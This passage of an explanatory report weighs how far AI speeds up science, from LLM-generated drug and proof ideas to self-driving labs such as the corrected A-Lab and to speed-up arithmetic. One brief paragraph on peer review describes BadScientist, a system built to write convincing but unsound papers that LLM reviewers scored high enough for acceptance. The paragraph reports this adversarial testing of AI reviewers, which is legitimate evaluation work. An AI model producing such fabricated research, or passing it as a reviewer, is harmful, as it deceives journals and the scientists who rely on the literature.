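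Most of the other hypotheses were simpler. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes them as largely of the form "this drug will work for that". The LLM has to find a promising match between an existing drug and a known disease. Robin's first success depended on a single paper that had already shown Y-27632 improving the same process in similar cells. Robin's makers accept that ripasudil is not a "move-37" moment, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. Move 37 was the startling AlphaGo move that Schmidt likes to cite. Robin's less obvious idea was KL001, an experimental drug that alters the cells' daily rhythm. Rodriques and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody had proposed that approach to the disease before.

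Unglamorous ideas can still help patients. A more serious problem is that neither paper establishes how much the AI added. Stuff notes that Gottweis and colleagues did not compare Co-Scientist with the computer methods biologists have developed over decades to find new uses for drugs. Many drugs harm leukaemia cells in a dish, so three successes out of five mean little unless we know how many an ordinary method would have found. A reader's comment on Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, suggests a cheap test in which each experiment includes a few low-ranked candidates. If they work as often as the top-ranked ones, the tournament's ranking is adding nothing.

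Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist relies on papers that are free to read and has little access to failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish. They also say it can repeat errors from the literature or introduce new ones. Both teams say that their drugs still need testing well beyond cells.

### Why mathematics moved faster

Mathematicians can check an idea without a laboratory. In February 2026 a group of them gave AI systems ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. They had kept the problems unpublished so that no model could have been trained on them. Google DeepMind reports that its system Aletheia solved six in the week allowed, the best result. One part of Aletheia writes a proof, and another checks it for flaws and sends it back for revision. The checking part works in ordinary language and can miss mistakes, whereas a computer can verify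 every step of a proof written in Lean, a formal language.

An LLM that is wrong nearly all the time can still be extremely useful if its mistakes are very easy to detect. Suppose that one in 200 of its ideas is right. A laboratory that can test ten of them has about a 5% chance of finding even one good idea (1 − 0.995^10). A mathematician with a proof checker can let the LLM make 10,000 attempts and keep the 50 or so that work. The checker also works on parts of a proof, so an agent can fix one faulty step before going on to the next.

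Biomedical research gains much less from generating ideas faster. Blekhman points out that if reading and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project's time, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by just under 5%.

Mathematicians can't use Lean to find out which theorems are worth proving. This hardly mattered in First Proof, because mathematicians had already chosen the problems. But predicting the next big discovery, as Schmidt put it, also means noticing a question that others have missed. A checked proof may still be hard to understand, too. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion" as AI produces proofs faster than people can absorb them.

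Some scientific problems fall between the two extremes, because a computer can score an answer against existing data. *NatureBench* (2026) collects 90 such problems from papers in *Nature*'s sister journals and hides the original method from the AI. The best agent tested, running on Claude Opus 4.7, clearly beat the published result on 16 of them. The agent had no web access, and stronger models have appeared since. Agents succeeded most often by turning the task into a familiar prediction problem, and seldom by inventing a new scientific method.

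LLMs may also help to choose which experiments to run. *Automating the Practice of Science* (2024) mentions BrainGPT, an LLM given extra training on neuroscience papers, which beat human experts at predicting the results of experiments. The task was to pick the genuine abstract of a paper from two versions, one with altered results. This is much easier than devising an experiment, but a laboratory with more ideas than it can test could use the skill to decide what to test first.

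### Has AI made scientists bolder?

Schmidt also expected AI to free scientists to try riskier ideas. The largest relevant study suggests the opposite. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, a preprint that *Nature* later published. According to Physics World, the papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. The team used a language model to identify the papers that relied on AI, then measured how widely they were spread across topics by placing each paper on a kind of map where similar papers sit close together.

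The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.85 times as many citations and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI use was also associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

These are correlations, and the first set is especially hard to interpret. Ambitious scientists in well-funded groups probably adopt new tools sooner, and they would have published more anyway. The narrowing could also reflect where AI works best, which is in areas with plentiful data that may have been crowded already. Most of the period came before ChatGPT, so the study is better evidence about older machine learning than about LLMs that suggest hypotheses. It doesn't support Schmidt's claim, but it can't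 show that AI made scientists more timid.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, come closer to showing cause and effect by studying a single tool, AlphaFold. They compared proteins whose structure was unknown before AlphaFold with proteins that already had a measured structure. Basic research on the first group rose by 15–40% relative to the second, which suggests that AlphaFold drew biologists towards neglected proteins. Hill and Stein found no such shift in early drug development, where a wrong choice costs more.

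The difference may depend on what each tool makes easier. AlphaFold supplied information about proteins that few people had studied, which made those proteins less risky to work on. A tool that speeds up the analysis of existing data mainly helps scientists who stay in fields that already have plenty of it. Career pressures also favor safe topics, and a scientist who needs three papers before the next grant application may well use AI to write safe ones. The Biologist's *AI won’t fix a broken system* cites a 2015 survey in which 69% of American scientists said that projects expected to yield quick results had too much influence on the direction of research.

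### AI as a peer reviewer

Journals have good reason to want help with peer review, since Blekhman reports that finding willing reviewers can now take months. In early tests, LLMs made comments much like those of human reviewers. In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford had GPT-4 review papers from *Nature* journals. About 31% of its points matched those of a given human reviewer, compared with 29% between two human reviewers of the same paper. The study did not measure how many real errors GPT-4 caught, and two reviewers can agree on a complaint that is wrong.

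The best trial so far used AI to help reviewers rather than replace them. At the 2025 meeting of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, the organisers randomly selected more than 20,000 reviews, and an LLM suggested improvements, such as making a vague criticism more specific. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. This use is sensible because the reviewer has read the paper and can ignore a bad suggestion.

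AI reviewers look much less reliable when someone is trying to fool them. Stuff describes BadScientist, a system designed to write "convincing but unsound" papers. LLM reviewers often flagged signs of fabrication in these papers but still gave them scores high enough for acceptance.

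## Self-driving labs that run and interpret experiments

LLMs can now propose more experiments than people have time to run. Schmidt expected self-driving labs to take over much of the work of running them.

### How a closed loop works

Laboratories have used robots for decades, mostly to repeat one procedure on many samples. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), robots can now do most of the routine operations in chemistry and biology, such as moving liquids and growing cells, but most lab automation remains "fixed and highly structured". A person decides in advance what goes into each sample and studies the results afterwards.

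In a closed loop, software makes those decisions:

1. A person sets a goal and some limits, such as the highest yield of a compound at furnace temperatures between 600 and 1,100°C.
2. The software picks a recipe.
3. Robots mix the ingredients, heat them and measure what comes out.
4. The software turns the raw measurement into a result, such as the percentage of the powder that is the desired compound.
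5. The software updates its model with the result and picks the next recipe. The cycle continues until the lab reaches the goal or runs out of options.

Suppose the lab has three results so far: a yield of 20% at 700°C, 50% at 800°C and 44% at 900°C. The software fits a curve to them and estimates the curve's uncertainty at each temperature. This uncertainty grows with distance from the nearest measurement. A common rule is to multiply the uncertainty by a number, k, add the result to the predicted yield, and choose the temperature with the highest total. The figures below are invented.

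| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Score if k = 1 | Score if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750°C | 36 | 5 | 41 | 46 |
| 840°C | 53 | 4 | 57 | 61 |
| 1,000°C | 30 | 20 | 50 | 70 |

With k = 1, the software picks 840°C, close to the best result so far. With k = 2, it picks 1,000°C, where the yield is probably lower but could be much higher. If the yield there is 15%, little uncertainty remains at that temperature, and the software picks 840°C next. This method is called Bayesian optimisation, and *How to accelerate the inorganic materials synthesis* describes it as a standard way to control fully automated labs.

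A closed loop can still miss a compound if, for example, it forms only around 620°C and none of the temperatures in the table would reveal it. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) describes tests in which an LLM had to work out an equation by choosing its own measurements. It found the right equation in all ten trials where it took at least three measurements across the important region, but it often failed to start looking there. The paper recommends spreading early experiments across wide gaps before concentrating on anything odd.

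The software can also vary only what the equipment allows. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write that existing self-driving labs "can only run the procedures they were built for". If a reaction needs someone to take the powder out halfway and grind it again, a lab without that step will never discover this, whatever temperatures it tries. Bai and colleagues are trying to get around this limit with a system that designs and sets up its own lab, and they have tested the system on making quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals).

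### The A-Lab and its "new" materials

The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is the most famous and most disputed self-driving lab. It makes inorganic powders of the kind used in batteries. In November 2023 its creators reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted.

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) started with compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. For each one, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five recipes based on similar known materials, and another model suggested a heating temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. The angles at which a crystal scatters X-rays depend on how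 its atoms are arranged, so software could compare the measured pattern with the one expected from the target compound.

When the target made up less than half of the product, the lab tried different ingredients. The algorithm that chose them used more chemistry than the one in the furnace example. It recorded which ingredients reacted with each other and avoided routes through intermediate compounds that left little energy to drive the last reaction. For one calcium iron phosphate, a new route raised that energy from 8 to 77 millielectronvolts per atom and increased the yield by about 70%.

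This feedback produced surprisingly few of the successes. Of the 36 compounds counted in the corrected paper, 30 came from the recipes based on the literature and only six needed it.

The serious problem was the claim that the compounds were new. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, recount how Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of them were. About two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. In a disordered crystal, two elements may share the same set of positions at random instead of each having its own. The databases behind the A-Lab's predictions contain only ordered structures, so a known disordered material could be mistaken for a new ordered one. Most of the remaining compounds were already in the literature.

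In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also checked the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 of the other 40 successes and finding four inconclusive. The corrected result is 36 out of 57, counting partly disordered versions of a target as successes.

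The corrected result is still useful, because making 36 compounds that a system has no recipe for is a fair test of the recipes it devises. But the correction removes the claim that made the A-Lab famous, that the compounds were new. A battery company looking for a material that nobody has made gains little from one that is merely missing from a training set. A review called *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* still repeats the original figure of 41 new compounds out of 58.

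Predicted materials often fail to form even when people do the experiments. Di Gianluca and colleagues took 34 predicted compounds from three large databases and tried to make them by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc. Most did not form as predicted, and ten came out as disordered versions. Only three were clearly new compounds with a predicted structure. The team had also taken some of its other compounds to be new until a more thorough literature search showed they were already known, the same mistake that embarrassed the A-Lab. By contrast, an earlier group that kept to one well-understood chemical family made 15 of its 16 predicted compounds. Choosing good targets may therefore matter more than how quickly a robotic lab can test them.

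Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab now gets through experiments about 100 times faster than a human researcher. It runs past midnight with nobody in the room. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the robots often can't recover, so a graduate student is alerted and tries to fix the fault remotely, using the lab's cameras. People also decide what the lab should investigate.

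The lab's next improvement is a furnace system that will track reactions as they take place. Researchers currently know only what goes into a furnace and what comes out. Tracking the reactions should help explain why a recipe failed, which may be more valuable than extra speed.

### LLMs in charge of the equipment

Most of the A-Lab's original programs did one narrow job each. In early 2026, OpenAI connected an LLM agent to the robots of Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company. The agent's task was to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which uses cells' protein-making machinery without keeping the cells alive. According to Scientific American, it ran more than 36,000 different reactions over several rounds and cut the cost of producing protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark.

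This is a real saving on something laboratories buy, and good evidence that an LLM can run a long series of experiments. The problem was also an extremely good fit for the equipment, because each reaction is a mixture of liquids in a tiny well and a machine can measure success as a number. An older optimisation method might also have found a much cheaper recipe given 36,000 tries on the same robots. Comparing the two would show how much the LLM contributed.

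Jason Kelly, chief executive of Ginkgo, which sells automated labs, says the experiment showed that the models are competent experimentalists. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, thinks that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence rather than the number of experiments. Each opinion suits the speaker's business, but a cheaper recipe for a known process is closer to the "slightly better drug" that Beam expects from brute force than to the big discoveries Schmidt had in mind.

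Google has also connected Co-Scientist to laboratory equipment. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from August, describes the system's work with a reactor that grows thin materials from hot gases. The system designed a safer way to make MXenes, which are sheet-like materials a few atoms thick. The reactor produced a layered material that resembled the intended one, but the team has not confirmed its atomic structure, so nobody yet knows whether the design worked. The team's caution is welcome after the A-Lab's experience.

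Co-Scientist did better with three known semiconductors. It adapted published recipes to the laboratory's equipment within minutes, and each material grew as a single layer on the first attempt. This could save a student weeks of trial and error, though the time saved depends on how many attempts a skilled person would have needed. Google's reactor was only semi-automated, and Schmidgall and colleagues describe their results as progress towards a closed loop.

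Chemistry has come closest to Schmidt's prediction that AI would devise experiments itself. In June 2026 OpenAI and Molecule.one, a company with a robotic lab, announced that they had improved a difficult reaction used to make drugs. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* states that the AI picked the research area, generated and rated the proposals, and ran the experiments. The company has since worked with Google DeepMind on a new process that turns common ingredients into drug-like molecules, and reports that Gemini 4 and its own AI conceived and validated the process in 31 days. Most of these molecules do not appear in two large commercial catalogues, according to *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* on the trade site chemeurope. All of these claims come from the companies involved, which describe the work as "near-autonomous", so people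 still had some part in it.

### Who can use these labs, and for what

Schmidt gave three examples in 2023: Emerald, Artificial and Argonne. Emerald is a cloud lab, and Artificial makes software for coordinating lab equipment. Argonne now has several labs that aim to automatically use the results of each experiment to choose the next one. In one, a robotic arm makes and tests filtering membranes. In another, robots test small proteins that might kill drug-resistant microbes.

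Argonne National Laboratory's *Inside Argonne’s push toward autonomous scientific discovery* says that self-driving labs could eventually make discovery tens to hundreds of times faster, but answers "Not yet" to the question of whether the whole system already works faster than a human scientist. This need not contradict the A-Lab's hundredfold figure, because a lab can finish each experiment much sooner than a person would and still take as long to reach a useful conclusion.

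The cloud-lab model has spread. Ginkgo now lets scientists anywhere submit an experiment, see a price and have the work done remotely. Kelly promotes it as a way to run experiments overnight and "wake up in the morning to data".

The US government is paying for much of the new equipment. In December 2025 the energy secretary opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, part of the federal Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy also funds OPAL, a platform for autonomous labs that involves Argonne and three other national laboratories, according to *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (2026). *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) lists a 2025 National Science Foundation call for proposals for a network of programmable cloud labs. The foundation is also working on shared standards for hardware, software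 and data, because without them instructions written for one lab may not run in another.

Ordinary research groups can afford small-scale automation. *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026) lists a basic liquid-handling robot at $15,950, or up to $23,850 with pipettes. But a robot that moves liquids is only one part of a self-driving lab. The Innovative Genomics Institute in California spent about $1 million on a system that isolates microbes from cattle, and still employs an automation engineer and a microbiologist to run it.

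An automated lab can run many experiments without much autonomy. Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. Its robots treat and photograph cells in plates with 1,536 tiny wells, and AI looks for patterns in the images. This works because millions of experiments can share the same few steps.

Many important experiments have no such steps to share. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that labs can automate "mostly some chemistry experiments" and that animals make it much harder. A mouse needs time to grow, fall ill and respond to treatment. Zitnik (2026) adds in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biomedical test is slow and expensive and gives researchers only part of the information they need. One ambiguous result every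 three months gives a self-driving lab little data to learn from.

Manual skill matters even in the A-Lab. Two of the compounds it failed to make formed only after people reground the powders by hand and heated them to a higher temperature, which its software could not do. In the lab's early days, the team had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could press the start button.

### How much faster research becomes

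The September 2026 survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech gives some idea of how these limits affect scientists. Codreanu and colleagues asked 637 researchers in the US and UK about their use of AI, and the researchers reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

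*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu (Gamble, 2026), reports that nearly a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. The later stage is therefore not always the laboratory. Checking the AI's output also takes time. Among scientists who saved time with AI, almost nine in ten spent more than a tenth of the time saved on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

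The survey recruited its participants through online panels, so it may include too many frequent users of AI. The answers are also participants' own estimates, and scientists who like a tool may overstate how much time it saves. The researchers did not measure whether the untested hypotheses were any good. Codreanu suspects that many deserve testing, but the backlog is a much smaller problem if they don't.

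Even when thinking takes up far more of a project than the 5% in Blekhman's example, speeding it up has a limited effect. Suppose thinking, reading and analysis take up 40% of a project, and AI makes them ten times faster. That 40% shrinks to 4% while the other 60% stays the same, so the project takes 64% of its original time and is about 1.6 times as fast (1 / 0.64). Even if that work took no time, the project would be only 1.67 times as fast (1 / 0.6).

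Checking reduces the gain further. In this example, AI has saved 36% of the project's original time. If scientists spend a quarter of that on checking, the project takes 73% of its original time and the speed-up falls to about 1.4. But if a self-driving lab makes the other 60% twice as fast, and checking takes no time, the whole project becomes nearly three times faster (1 / 0.34). Once AI has sped up the thinking, modest improvements in the laboratory save far more time than speeding up the thinking further.

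In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied how academics use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages. Yet 98% of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. They may be right, but the increase could be anywhere from 1.1-fold to 100-fold.

Measurements of actual discoveries would be stronger evidence than surveys, but the best-known attempt has been discredited. A 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student reported that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The 44% figure is therefore not reliable evidence that AI speeds up materials research.

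### Would cheaper experiments improve replication?

Scientists often skip replication because it costs money and earns little credit. A robot makes replication cheaper because it can repeat a procedure overnight. A cloud lab could let an outside group rerun the original instructions without buying any equipment. So there is a good case that automated labs will make more replication possible, at least for experiments that robots can do.

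More repeats would not have caught the main error in the A-Lab's paper, though they would catch flukes and careless handling. If the lab had made each compound ten times, it would probably have got the same X-ray patterns and made the same mistaken claims of novelty. Leeman and colleagues found the problem by reanalysing the existing data with different assumptions about what a disordered crystal looks like.

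A cloud lab has a similar weakness if the second group uses the same machines as the first. A badly calibrated sensor will give both groups the same wrong answer, and their agreement will make it look more reliable. The better test is to send the instructions to a lab with different equipment and have other people, or at least different software, interpret the results. That costs more than repeating the experiment on the same machines, and journals and funders would have to reward scientists for doing it.
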